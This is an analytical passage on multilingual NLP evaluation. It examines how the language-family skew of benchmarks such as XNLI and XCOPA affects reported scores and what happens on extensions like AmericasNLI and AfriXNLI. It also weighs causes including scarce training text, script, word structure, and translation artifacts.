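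*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. The researchers gave eight models 980 science and mathematics questions with images, translated into three Indo-Aryan and three Dravidian languages of India. All eight lost more accuracy, relative to English, in the Dravidian languages. The extra loss was 0.1 points for one model, between 1.7 and 4.6 for six, and 13.2 for Aya-Vision-8B. It was statistically significant for only two models, since each family had just three languages. The sample gives both families equal weight, so its plain average needs no correction. If the researchers had tested only Indo-Aryan languages, the average loss would have been roughly one to two points smaller for the six models in the middle and almost seven points smaller for Aya-Vision-8B.

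Correcting the skew may change models' rankings less than their scores. *DEPART* (2026) measured how much seven open-weight models agree on which languages are hard, using Kendall's *W*, a statistic that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. *W* was 0.70 across 62 languages on Belebele, a reading test, and 0.73 across 15 languages on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions. When models find the same languages hard, giving those languages more weight lowers all the models' averages together.

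*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a statistic that the skew barely affects. The statistic, *W*, measures how much languages agree on which questions are hard. The researchers worried that a cluster of similar European languages had inflated it, so they removed all six Indo-European languages from MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems. With the remaining five languages, *W* rose from 0.526 to 0.553.

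The rise in *W* is misleading because *W* tends to be higher when fewer languages are compared. The average rank correlation between pairs of languages, which is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1) for *m* languages, fell from 0.48 to 0.44. The Indo-European languages therefore raised the agreement slightly, but it hardly depends on them, so the researchers' conclusion still holds.

In larger collections, the plain average can hide very low scores. On the translated questions of *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, the best proprietary model scores 68 points lower on its worst language than on its best. In a plain average over the 131 language varieties, one variety 68 points below the rest lowers the result by about half a point. In an average over nineteen families, it would lower the result by 3.6 points if it were the only member of its family.

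Such an average would give a lot of weight to limited evidence. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of recent benchmarks, found many families with fewer than five languages and 48 languages with only one evaluation result. It is therefore common in newer tests too for one or a few languages to represent a whole family, as Swahili does in XNLI.

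Reweighting also cannot correct for a missing group. All the languages in XQuAD and MLQA are Eurasian under Ponti and colleagues' rule, so their averages by macro-area equal their plain averages, and no weighting can show how XLM-R would have done on the same questions in Quechua or Yoruba. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) used machine translation to extend four tasks to 198 languages. It found that the usual test languages represent other well-resourced languages fairly well but lead researchers to overestimate performance in languages with little data.

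## How do models do when the tests are extended to languages left out?

XLM-R averages 79% on the fifteen languages of XNLI. On the same task, it averages about 50% in sixteen African languages, of which XNLI includes only Swahili, and about 43% in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas. Guessing would give 33%. The lower figures come from teams who had people translate part of XNLI into languages it left out. Because the task and labels stay the same, these sets are the closest thing to a controlled test of how the choice of languages affects scores. Other teams have made versions for Indian languages (IndicXNLI) and Basque (XNLIeu), but the African and American sets go furthest beyond Eurasia.

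### Ten Indigenous languages of the Americas

*AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2021) extends XNLI to ten languages from eight families, none of which appears in the four older benchmarks. Quechua and Guaraní have millions of speakers, while fewer than a hundred people speak the variety of Otomí in the test. The translators worked from the Spanish version of XNLI because it is easier to find people who can translate into these languages from Spanish than from English. The team used only conversations, letters and telephone calls, which it judged easiest to translate. Each language has about 750 test items, compared with about 5,000 per language in XNLI.

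The team trained XLM-R Base, the smaller version of XLM-R, on English examples. It averaged 74.2% on XNLI's fifteen languages and 38.5% on the ten new American ones. Its lowest XNLI score was 64.4%, in Swahili, and its highest score on the new languages was 42.6%, in Nahuatl. With 750 items, a score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the ranking of the ten languages means little. The model may have done no better than guessing in Aymara, where it scored 36.1%.

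Poor translations could also have lowered the scores. To check this, an annotator judged 450 of the Bribri pairs and chose the original label for 76% of them, compared with 82% for the same pairs in English and 72% in Spanish. The Bribri pairs therefore still make sense to a human reader, but the team did not check the other nine languages.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then tried to improve the scores. One method was further pretraining, which means training the model on text in the new language before it learns the task. Another was to machine-translate the Spanish training examples into the new language and train on the translations. The table gives the accuracy of XLM-R Base in each case, with the number of sentences the team had for each language.

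| Language | Family | Sentences | No adaptation | Further pretraining | Translated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | Quechuan | 125,008 | 37.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Guaraní | Tupi-Guaraní | 26,032 | 39.5 | 52.4 | 58.9 |
| Nahuatl | Uto-Aztecan | 16,145 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 55.3 |
| Rarámuri | Uto-Aztecan | 14,720 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 42.0 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | Panoan | 14,592 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 |
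| Wixarika | Uto-Aztecan | 8,966 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 43.2 |
| Bribri | Chibchan | 7,508 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Aymara | Aymaran | 6,531 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 50.0 |
| Otomí | Oto-Manguean | 4,889 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| Asháninka | Arawak | 3,883 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 42.5 |
| **Average** | | | 38.5 | 43.7 | 49.1 |

Further pretraining helped most for the languages with the most text. Quechua gained almost 25 points and came within three points of Swahili's score, while Otomí and Bribri gained nothing.

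Training on translated examples gave the best average, which surprised Ebrahimi and colleagues because the translations were so bad. Some consisted of one word or syllable repeated over and over. But part of the gain is probably spurious. The team also trained a model on the hypotheses alone, so it could not compare them with the premises as the task requires. After training on translated examples, it still scored 44.2%, only five points less than the model given both sentences, so it could evidently guess some answers from the wording of the hypotheses. After further pretraining, the hypothesis-only score was about 36%, so that method's smaller gain is better evidence that the model had learned something about the languages.

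The larger version of XLM-R, the one whose XNLI scores the reweighting calculations used, averaged 42.6% without adaptation and 48.7% after further pretraining.

### Fifteen more African languages

AfriXNLI is the inference part of *IrokoBench*, a set of African-language tests. To build it, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) recruited professional translators for fifteen languages and reused XNLI's English, French and Swahili items. Each language has 600 test items, drawn equally from XNLI's ten text sources. The translators worked from French for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, and from English for the other languages.

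AfriXNLI adds no new language family to XNLI. Twelve of its fifteen languages are Niger-Congo, like Swahili, and the other three (Amharic, Hausa and Oromo) are Afro-Asiatic, like Arabic. But it can test whether Swahili, the only Niger-Congo language in XNLI, represents its family well. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 71.5% in Swahili and averaged 70.1% in six other Bantu languages, including Zulu and Xhosa. In the five West African languages of the family, it averaged 57.2%, ranging from 68.2% in Igbo to 45.0% in Ewe. The Swahili score is therefore a good estimate of how GPT-4o does in Bantu languages, but it greatly overestimates how the model does in Ewe, Twi or Wolof.

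These averages leave out Lingala, the seventh of the new Bantu languages, because its scores look wrong. Adelani and colleagues print a full comparison for five models, and all five, including one pretrained on Lingala text, scored between 32% and 34% in Lingala, which is chance. But on a knowledge test with the same languages, GPT-4o scored 61% in Lingala, slightly above its average for African languages. The most likely explanation is a fault in the Lingala data, such as labels that don't match their sentence pairs. Dropping Lingala raises GPT-4o's average for African languages on the sentence-pair test from 64.3% to 66.4%.

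Reusing XNLI items causes a different problem, because models may have trained on them. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, found that 1,047 of AfriXNLI's 1,050 English items appear word for word in XNLI. Many publicly available models have trained on XNLI's development items, and some perhaps on its test items. One version of XLM-R scored 100% on the English test set, 97.8% on the Swahili one and 52.3% on average in the fifteen new languages. Ogunade considers the first two scores consistent with training on the test items, but the model's documentation neither confirms this nor rules it out. A second model had trained on the development items but apparently not on the test items. It scored 89.0% in English, 74.2% in Swahili and 54.5% in the new languages. Leaked items can therefore exaggerate the gap between old and new languages, but a large gap remains without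 them.

The two models nearly tie on the fifteen languages, but the first is 14.5 points better in Amharic and the second is 22 points better in Igbo, so the languages that look hardest depend partly on the model.

Only the developers of closed models know what the models were trained on. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* cites an earlier study that found GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro were likely contaminated with PAWS-X. XNLI has been public since 2018, so GPT-4o's English score may also be partly due to memorization.

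### How the set-up changes the gap

Adelani and colleagues trained AfroXLMR-76L, a version of XLM-R with further pretraining on 72 African languages, on 400,000 English inference examples before testing it. They tested the large chat models with instructions but no examples (a zero-shot prompt), then repeated the test with the African items machine-translated into English. The averages below cover all sixteen African languages, including Swahili and Lingala.

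| Model and set-up | English | African average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroXLMR-76L, trained on English examples | 88.2 | 65.7 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o, original languages | 89.2 | 64.3 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o, items translated into English | 89.2 | 52.1 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, original languages | 67.8 | 42.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, items translated into English | 67.8 | 49.0 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original languages | 57.3 | 38.0 | 19.3 |
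| Llama 3.1 70B, items translated into English | 57.3 | 42.8 | 14.5 |

Translation helped the two open models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, but hurt GPT-4o, apparently because GPT-4o understood the original text better than the program could translate it. Llama has the smallest gaps in the table but also the lowest scores. A model that did no better than guessing in every language would have no gap, so a gap means little without the scores.

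Prompts with five worked examples raised Gemma's African average by 13.2 points, to about 56%, but did not help GPT-4o. Adelani and colleagues tried five differently worded prompts and report each model's score with its best one. The African average for the open model Aya-101 ranged from 45.7% to 51.5% depending on the wording. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore be due to prompting alone.

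### Quechua and Haitian Creole in XCOPA

XCOPA is a different task in which each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. Ponti and colleagues trained XLM-R Large on 33,000 English questions about social situations, then on 400 English questions of the same type as XCOPA's. The model averaged 72.8% in the nine languages that were in its pretraining text, but scored 52.8% in Haitian Creole and 52.0% in Quechua, which were not.

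Ponti and colleagues tested ways of adapting XLM-R Base to Haitian and Quechua with few resources. They used 5.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Haitian text, 2.3 million of Quechua, and dictionaries of 5,000 word pairs. Without adaptation, the model scored 49.2% in Haitian and 51.0% in Quechua. Further pretraining on plain Quechua text raised the Quechua score to 57.9%, and the dictionary alone raised it to 57.4%. The best Haitian score, 58.6%, came from training on text in which they had replaced Haitian words with English ones wherever the dictionary allowed. In the same set-up, the nine familiar languages averaged 62.3%, so the team describes the adapted scores as almost comparable.

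That is fair but generous. Each score is based on 500 items, has a margin of error of more than four points, and is the best result from five methods. The baseline was also weak, since scores even in the familiar languages were only twelve points above guessing.

Translation helped far more with Haitian. When Ponti and colleagues used Google Translate to put the test items into English, RoBERTa Large, a model trained only on English, scored 73.8%. The Haitian items are clearly answerable, so XLM-R's problem was with the language itself. The method could not be used for Quechua, which needed it most, because Google Translate did not support Quechua at the time.

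To compare XCOPA with the inference tests, each score can be placed on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance) × 100

The table applies this to the unadapted XLM-R Large. The AfriXNLI figure is AfroXLMR-76L's average minus 16.1 points, its lead over XLM-R Large according to Adelani and colleagues.

| Test and languages | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) | Rescaled |
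|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 15 languages | 79.2 | 33.3 | 69 |
| AfriXNLI, 16 African languages | 49.6 | 33.3 | 24 |
| AmericasNLI, 10 languages | 42.6 | 33.3 | 14 |
| XCOPA, 9 languages in pretraining | 72.8 | 50 | 46 |
| XCOPA, Quechua and Haitian Creole | 52.4 | 50 | 5 |

XCOPA's 52% is closer to guessing than AmericasNLI's 43%, even though it is higher. The comparison is rough because the teams trained the model separately and the two inference extensions use different subsets of XNLI. Those differences could explain a few points, but not a fall from 69 to 24 or 14.

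### Models of 2025 and 2026

Among closed models, the gap on AfriXNLI hardly changed between 2024 and early 2025. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, give scores for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both released in 2025, averaged over fourteen African languages. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) selected these languages in *AfroBench* to reduce the cost of testing. The selection leaves out Ewe and Twi, two of GPT-4o's weakest languages, so the table uses GPT-4o averages recalculated over the same fourteen. The table also includes two other tests from *IrokoBench*, AfriMMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and AfriMGSM (school mathematics problems). Each cell gives the English score, the African average and the gap.

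| Test | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4.1 (2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI | 89.2 / 66.3 / 22.9 | 88.5 / 67.5 / 21.0 | 87.0 / 66.5 / 20.5 |
| AfriMMLU | 87.4 / 63.1 / 24.3 | 71.4 / 60.2 / 11.2 | 80.8 / 57.8 / 23.0 |
| AfriMGSM | 84.0 / 57.3 / 26.7 | 82.4 / 59.9 / 22.5 | 92.8 / 67.5 / 25.3 |

On AfriXNLI, the newer models narrowed the gap by about two points. A lower English score accounts for more than a third of that for GPT-4.1 and nearly all of it for Gemini. With 600 English items, a two-point change could be chance. Without the recalculation, GPT-4o's gap would be 24.9 points and the improvement would look about twice as large. On AfriMMLU, GPT-4.1's African average is lower than GPT-4o's and its English score is sixteen points lower, so its small gap isn't progress either. Gemini made the clearest gain, ten points on African mathematics, but its English score rose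 by almost nine, so the gap stayed about the same.

AfroXLMR-76L, which has 559 million parameters, averages 66.7% on the same fourteen languages of AfriXNLI. GPT-4.1 scores less than a point higher. A small model with African-language text in its pretraining and thousands of English examples of the task could still score about as well as the large closed models of early 2025.

Open models improved more. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, both with 27 billion parameters, the AfriXNLI average rose from 43.7% to 51.2%, while the English score fell from 67.8% to 65.5%. The gap shrank from 24 points to 14, mostly because scores in the African languages rose.

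Further training on African text still helps, though less than it helped XLM-R. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained open models on about 23 billion tokens, mostly in twenty African languages. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 went from 39.8% to 45.2% on AfriXNLI. Adding code, mathematics and machine-translated text to the training data improved its mathematics but brought no further gain on inference. These figures are not comparable with the 51.2%, because the models were not trained to follow instructions and the average covers only languages included in the further training.

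The closed-model scores above are from early 2025. OpenAI and Google have since released several stronger generations of models, so the gap for the best models of late 2026 could be quite different.

### The XNLI average with missing families added

The extensions make it possible to see how much the original average depended on which families were absent. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the scores of XLM-R Base in each of XNLI's fifteen languages as well as in their own ten, so the averages can be worked out for both:

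| Average for XLM-R Base | XNLI alone | XNLI with AmericasNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 15 | 25 |
| Families | 7 | 15 |
| Plain average | 74.2 | 59.9 |
| Average by family | 72.2 | 54.2 |

Giving XNLI's language families equal weight lowers the average by two points, and adding the eight language families from the Americas lowers it by another eighteen. Reweighting can therefore correct only a small part of the error if the hardest languages are missing from the sample. The corrections of one to five points calculated for the older benchmarks are probably far too small to reflect performance across all languages.

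The new figure of 54.2% is not the right answer either, because it depends on how many unfamiliar languages someone adds, and Ebrahimi and colleagues deliberately chose languages with little or no digital text. Still, XLM-R was pretrained on about a hundred of the world's more than seven thousand languages, so Bribri, which was left out, is more typical in that respect than German. If languages are weighted by number of speakers, the ten American languages matter much less, because together they have only around 20 million. The fifteen languages that AfriXNLI adds can't be discounted for that reason, since they have about 400 million speakers between them, if second-language speakers are included and people who speak two of the languages are counted twice.

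The new languages differ from the old ones in family, region and amount of available text, so a drop in scores alone is not enough to tell which difference is responsible. The translated items also keep XNLI's largely American subject matter, and a test originally written in Quechua or Hausa might give different results. None of these extensions includes an Australian or Trans-New Guinea language, and an audit of 51 recent benchmarks found almost no coverage of Oceania or the Americas.

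## Is language family or region the cause, or is it something that goes with them?

A language model learns from text, so language family can affect a score only through what related languages share, such as vocabulary and grammar, and region only through what neighbouring languages have in common, such as borrowed words or how much their speakers write online. Researchers have proposed more direct explanations for low scores outside the usual families: less training text, a different script, words that break into many pieces, distance from English, and faults that translation introduces into the test.

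### Less training text

A model trained on little text in a language has had few chances to learn what its words mean. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by how much plain text and labelled data developers could use. They estimated plain text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by counting entries in two catalogues of language resources.

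| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

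Swahili is in class 2. In *DEPART*, the mean score of seven open-weight models rose steadily with class, from 0.43 in class 1 to 0.68 in class 5 on knowledge tests, and from 0.38 to 0.71 on reasoning tests. The benchmarks cover different languages, which could distort these means, so the researchers also standardised the scores within each benchmark. Every pair of classes still differed significantly.

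The classes are only a rough guide to how much text in each language a particular model was trained on. *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (2024) reports correlations between the classes and each language's share of a model's pretraining text of 0.52 for mBERT, 0.48 for XLM-R and 0.18 for GPT-3. Indonesian, for example, is among the three languages with the most text in XLM-R's pretraining data but ranks 22nd in mBERT's, according to *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*.

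The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that vary the training text within a single language. XLM-R gained almost 25 points in Quechua from further pretraining on Quechua text, while the family, region, script and test items stayed the same. *BLiMPPI* (2026) compares different models on whether they prefer grammatical sentences with polarity items, words such as "ever" that fit only in certain contexts. All the models came close to a perfect score in English, Russian, German and Spanish. In languages with few resources, only models trained on that one language, or on a balanced mix of languages, came close. If those languages were hard in themselves, the single-language models should have struggled too.

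In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) found a similar dependence on pretraining. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic of a sentence in one language and tested them in others, using translations of the same sentences in 194 languages. For classifiers using mBERT's representations, average accuracy was 68.3% when mBERT's pretraining data included both languages, 46.5% when it included only the test language, 36.1% when it included only the classifier's training language and 33.2% when it included neither.

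In *M-GATE* (2026), translation quality mostly follows a language's share of the web, but Maltese does far better than its tiny share predicts. *M-GATE* suggests that Maltese's status as an official language of the European Union has produced carefully translated text that is missing from web counts. *Exploring the Maze of Multilingual Modeling* (2023) found different scores for languages in the same resource class but different families, and outside class 5 a higher class did not reliably bring a higher score. The classes match real training data only loosely, so these differences may reflect a poor measure of text as much as an effect of family.

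### Script and word structure

Models cut text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. What a model learns from a name or loanword in English may carry over to Spanish, because the two languages share a script and so can share pieces. Languages with different scripts cannot share pieces in this way.

Hindi and Urdu come close to a natural experiment on script within XNLI. Their everyday grammar and vocabulary are nearly the same, they belong to the same branch of Indo-European, and they come from the same region, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. XLM-R scores almost four points higher in Hindi than in Urdu. Urdu also has less training text, so script may not explain the whole gap.

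Blaschke and colleagues tested the effect of script by converting all their sentences to Latin letters. With simple classifiers that counted character sequences and had no pretraining, average accuracy in a new language rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%. The gain may be larger for languages whose script was absent from a model's pretraining data, and *Does mBERT understand Romansh?* (2023) cites an earlier study in which transliteration helped such languages a great deal. But XLM-R's pretraining data included all fifteen XNLI languages, so unseen scripts cannot explain its XNLI scores.

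Word structure could matter because a language with many prefixes and suffixes has many word forms, most of them rare. In Swahili, for example, "I will love you" is one word, *nitakupenda*. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for a model, may split this word at points that don't match its meaningful parts, and the model then has to work out the meaning from those pieces.

This mechanism alone probably does not explain Swahili's score. Turkish has the highest morphological complexity score in the comparison by Samardžić and colleagues, yet XLM-R does almost seven points better on XNLI in Turkish than in Swahili. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) supports this. It tested models on inflecting invented words and found that the number of speakers predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did. It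 covered only Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, so the result is weak evidence about languages unlike these.

### Distance from English

In zero-shot transfer, a model trains on English examples, so the patterns it learns should carry over more easily to languages with word order and grammatical marking similar to those of English.

Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, tested how well similarity to English predicts scores. They trained mBERT and XLM-R Base on English examples, tested them on the other languages of XNLI and XQuAD, and correlated the scores with five measures of similarity from lang2vec and with the amount of pretraining text in each language:

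| Predictor | XNLI, XLM-R | XNLI, mBERT | XQuAD, XLM-R | XQuAD, mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Amount of pretraining text | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Family | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Location | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Inventory of sounds | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Other sound properties | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

Language family ranks third of six predictors on XNLI, and on XQuAD it predicts XLM-R's scores about as well as the amount of text does. It mattered less when Lauscher and colleagues looked for the best combination of predictors. They fitted ten combinations across five tasks and two models, and family entered only the one for mBERT on XNLI. For XLM-R on XNLI, the best combination gave almost equal weight to syntax and amount of text, and it predicted the score of a language not used to fit it to within two points on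 average.

Language family can still matter when it is left out as a predictor. Lauscher and colleagues point out that languages closer to English also tend to have more pretraining text, so one predictor can stand in for another. On XQuAD, for example, similarity in sound best predicted XLM-R's scores, although the model takes only text as input. With only ten or fourteen languages to fit, a measure can correlate strongly with scores without affecting them.

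The family measure was also unlikely to do better, because similarity in family to English is zero for every language outside Indo-European. Swahili and Vietnamese therefore get the same value, although XLM-R Base scored more than ten points lower in Swahili than in Vietnamese. Within Indo-European, only the European languages have an advantage in XNLI. XLM-R Base fell 14.2 points below its English score in Hindi and 17.3 in Urdu, which are both Indo-European, but between 9.7 and 13.0 points in Vietnamese, Mandarin, Turkish, Thai and Arabic, which are not.

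English may not be the right reference point for newer models. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) modelled GPT-4o's accuracy on a language's distance from English and from Spanish, along with its script and number of speakers. Accuracy fell steeply with distance from Spanish (coefficient −0.6) and rose slightly with distance from English (0.1). Several models did worst in Greek and Japanese. Greek is Indo-European and Japanese is in Joshi and colleagues' best-resourced class, so neither family nor amount of text would have predicted their low scores.

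### Faults introduced by translation

Every XNLI test set except the English one is a translation, and translation itself can lower scores. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) traces the problem to the deliberate choice to translate premises and hypotheses separately. As a result, a word that appears in both English sentences may be translated in two different ways. Models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words, so XLM-R chose entailment for only 27.0% of pairs in the translated sets, when the correct share is a third.

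To test this explanation, the researchers trained XLM-R on the same kind of text. They machine-translated the English training pairs into Finnish, which is not an XNLI language, translating each sentence separately. The table gives accuracy on XNLI's development items. The family averages are calculated from the per-language scores that Artetxe and colleagues published.

| Languages | Trained on English originals | Trained on Finnish translations |
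|---|---|---|
| English | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Eight other Indo-European languages | 81.5 | 83.9 |
| Six languages from other families | 78.9 | 81.6 |
| Swahili alone | 72.8 | 76.5 |

The average gap between English and the other fourteen languages shrank from 10.0 points to 7.3, so more than a quarter of the original gap came from the translation. The gap between the Indo-European languages and the six non-Indo-European languages hardly changed, from 2.7 points to 2.3, because the fault affects every translated set. The fault therefore exaggerates the difference between English and other languages but explains very little of the difference between families.

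In a second experiment, Artetxe and colleagues reversed the direction by having native speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish and then having the items translated into English. XLM-R, trained on English, scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals and 77.5% on the English translations, so moving to translated text lowered its score more than moving to another language did. This might not hold for languages less similar to English than Spanish.

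XQuAD and MLQA are less affected, because their translators could see each question together with the text that answered it. Training on translations improved XLM-R's average by at most half a point on XQuAD and 0.2 points on MLQA, so the gaps in those benchmarks need another explanation.

### Studies that weigh several causes together

A correlation with one factor can hide the effect of another, so some researchers put several into one statistical model. *DEPART* does this for 63 languages. Before any explanatory factors go in, a typical language sits 7.8 points above or below the average on knowledge tests and 8.8 on reasoning tests, after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The researchers then add each language's resource class, script, family, and distance from English in syntax, sound and location. The share explained is

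*R*² = 1 − (*σ* after)² / (*σ* before)²

where *σ* is the typical deviation. It comes to 79% for knowledge tests and 92% for reasoning, which means that the typical deviation falls to about 3.6 points and 2.5 points.

These figures give the joint contribution of all the factors, without separating family from text. They may also overstate how well the statistical model explains the scores, because a family represented by a single language gets its own effect, which can absorb whatever is peculiar to that language. The researchers then added two properties of each language model: how many pieces it splits a word into, and how closely its internal representation of a language resembles its representation of English. Resemblance to English was the strongest predictor, with each standard deviation adding 6.5 points to the predicted score on knowledge tests and 9.4 on reasoning tests. But more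 text or a grammar closer to English could each increase that resemblance, so it is better seen as a step between the causes and the score than as a sixth cause.

*Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) separates the effects of training data and distance between languages more directly, using translations by Meta's Llama 2. On a common scale, one of its regressions gives coefficients of −0.017 for distance, 0.013 for training data and 0.007 for their interaction. Distance therefore does less harm where there is more training data. Its coefficient is −0.010 for a language with training data one standard deviation above average, and −0.024 for one as far below. Training data and distance are thus not strictly competing explanations, and a language that is both distant and short of training data suffers more than the two separate effects would suggest. The result cannot isolate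 family because the distance measure averages ancestry with location, grammar, sound and spelling.

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turned the features in WALS into multiple-choice questions about 2,660 languages. Models answer the same questions about each language, such as how it marks the plural, without having to read the language itself, so its script and word structure matter little. GPT-4o answered 36.7% correctly. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than its location, family or social status. This result may not transfer to XNLI, because knowing facts about a language is a different skill from understanding text in it.

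Region can affect both the language of a question and its subject. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares 24 models on questions with and without regional content, in English and in the original language. The share of regional questions that a model got right in English but wrong in the original language ranged from 9.3% to 57.5%. These errors were about as common on questions with no regional content, so the researchers attribute most of the problem to language and a smaller additional gap to regional knowledge. Larger open models scored higher overall, but there was no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the other languages was smaller for them.

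Region may still matter indirectly, by influencing how much text and research a language gets. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) counted the papers that mention each language and tried to predict that count from the number of speakers or from their GDP. They divided each country's GDP among its language communities by population, so the 1.7 million speakers of Nahuatl, about 1.3% of Mexico's population, get 1.3% of its GDP. GDP predicted the number of papers clearly better than the number of speakers did, although the two measures overlap. Blasi and colleagues conclude that the wealth of a language's users drives the development of its technology more than demand does. Their regression predicts papers, not model scores, but wealth could plausibly affect the supply of digital text in the same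 way.

If where people live affects how much they publish online, and that affects how well a model learns their language, then region and text are not competing causes. A regression that holds the amount of text constant would leave little for region to explain, even if region had helped to determine that amount.

### Why the four benchmarks cannot separate the causes

XNLI has one African language, which is also its only Niger-Congo language and the only one that mostly uses prefixes. Suppose someone tries to estimate these three effects from XNLI scores with the equation

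score = *m* + *bA* + *cN* + *dP*

where *A*, *N* and *P* are 1 for a language that is African, Niger-Congo and prefixing, and 0 otherwise. All three are 1 for Swahili and 0 for every other language, if Arabic counts as Eurasian. The data therefore determine only the sum *b* + *c* + *d*. XLM-R scores 71.2% in Swahili and 78.0% on average in the five other languages outside Indo-European, so the sum is −6.8. Africa could account for all of it, or the family, or the prefixes, and each answer fits the scores equally well. A larger number of test items would not help, because the problem is the number of languages.

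The amount of text varies by degree, so other languages give some information about its effect. Urdu is Indo-European, Asian and not prefixing, but like Swahili it has fewer resources than the other XNLI languages. XLM-R scores almost the same in the two languages, so scarce text could produce a score as low as Swahili's without any effect of family or region. But in the results that Artetxe and colleagues compiled, mBERT scores 58.0% in Urdu and 50.4% in Swahili, so something besides a shared shortage of text seems to lower that model's Swahili score.

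The other three benchmarks provide even less evidence, because none includes a language from sub-Saharan Africa. Mandarin is the only Sino-Tibetan language in XQuAD, so an effect of the family could not be distinguished from an effect of Mandarin itself or of Chinese script.

Languages that break the usual links between family, region and resources would help separate these causes, but even a well-chosen pair can leave doubts. Joshi and colleagues compare Arabic with Amharic, the second most spoken Semitic language. A multilingual encoder failed to match English sentences to their Amharic translations 60.7% of the time, compared with 7.8% for Arabic, so a shared family does not guarantee similar scores. Joshi and colleagues link the difference to nine grammatical properties of Amharic that none of the better-resourced languages has. But Amharic also has far less text and its own script, and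 the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the gap. Error rates do not consistently fall as the amount of text rises either. Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria in class 1, had an error rate of 39.1%, lower than the 45.6% for Swahili in class 2.

### Does the skew matter if scarce text is the real cause?

One could conclude from this that a benchmark's choice of language families is harmless. If models do badly in Swahili because they were trained on too little Swahili text, then neither Swahili's ancestry nor the share of Indo-European languages in XNLI matters.

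The error in a benchmark average depends on the size of the gap between groups, not on what causes the gap. In the formula (*w* − *t*)(*a* − *b*), *a* and *b* can be the scores for well-documented and poorly documented languages as well as for language families. Of the 2,485 languages that Joshi and colleagues classified, 97% are in classes 0 and 1, and XNLI includes none of them. The share of languages in classes 2 to 5 is therefore 1 in XNLI (*w*) and 0.03 in the world (*t*), so the XNLI average overstates performance across languages by 97% of the gap between the two groups. By comparison, the skew towards Indo-European adds only about 54% of the gap between families. Weighting by speakers reduces the error to just over a quarter of the gap, since classes 0 and 1 have about 2.0 of 7.5 billion speakers. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* reports an overestimate of up to 7%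 for low-resource languages.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is scarce text, a benchmark needs more languages with little text, including Indo-European ones such as Irish, Konkani and Bhojpuri. Adding Indonesian would bring in a missing family but would reveal less about scarcity, because Indonesian has a large Wikipedia and plenty of web text. If the cause is grammar, the benchmark needs languages with unfamiliar structures, however much text they have. If the cause is faulty translation, the benchmark needs tests that people write in each language, or translators who see each item whole, and no change to the model would remove the faults.

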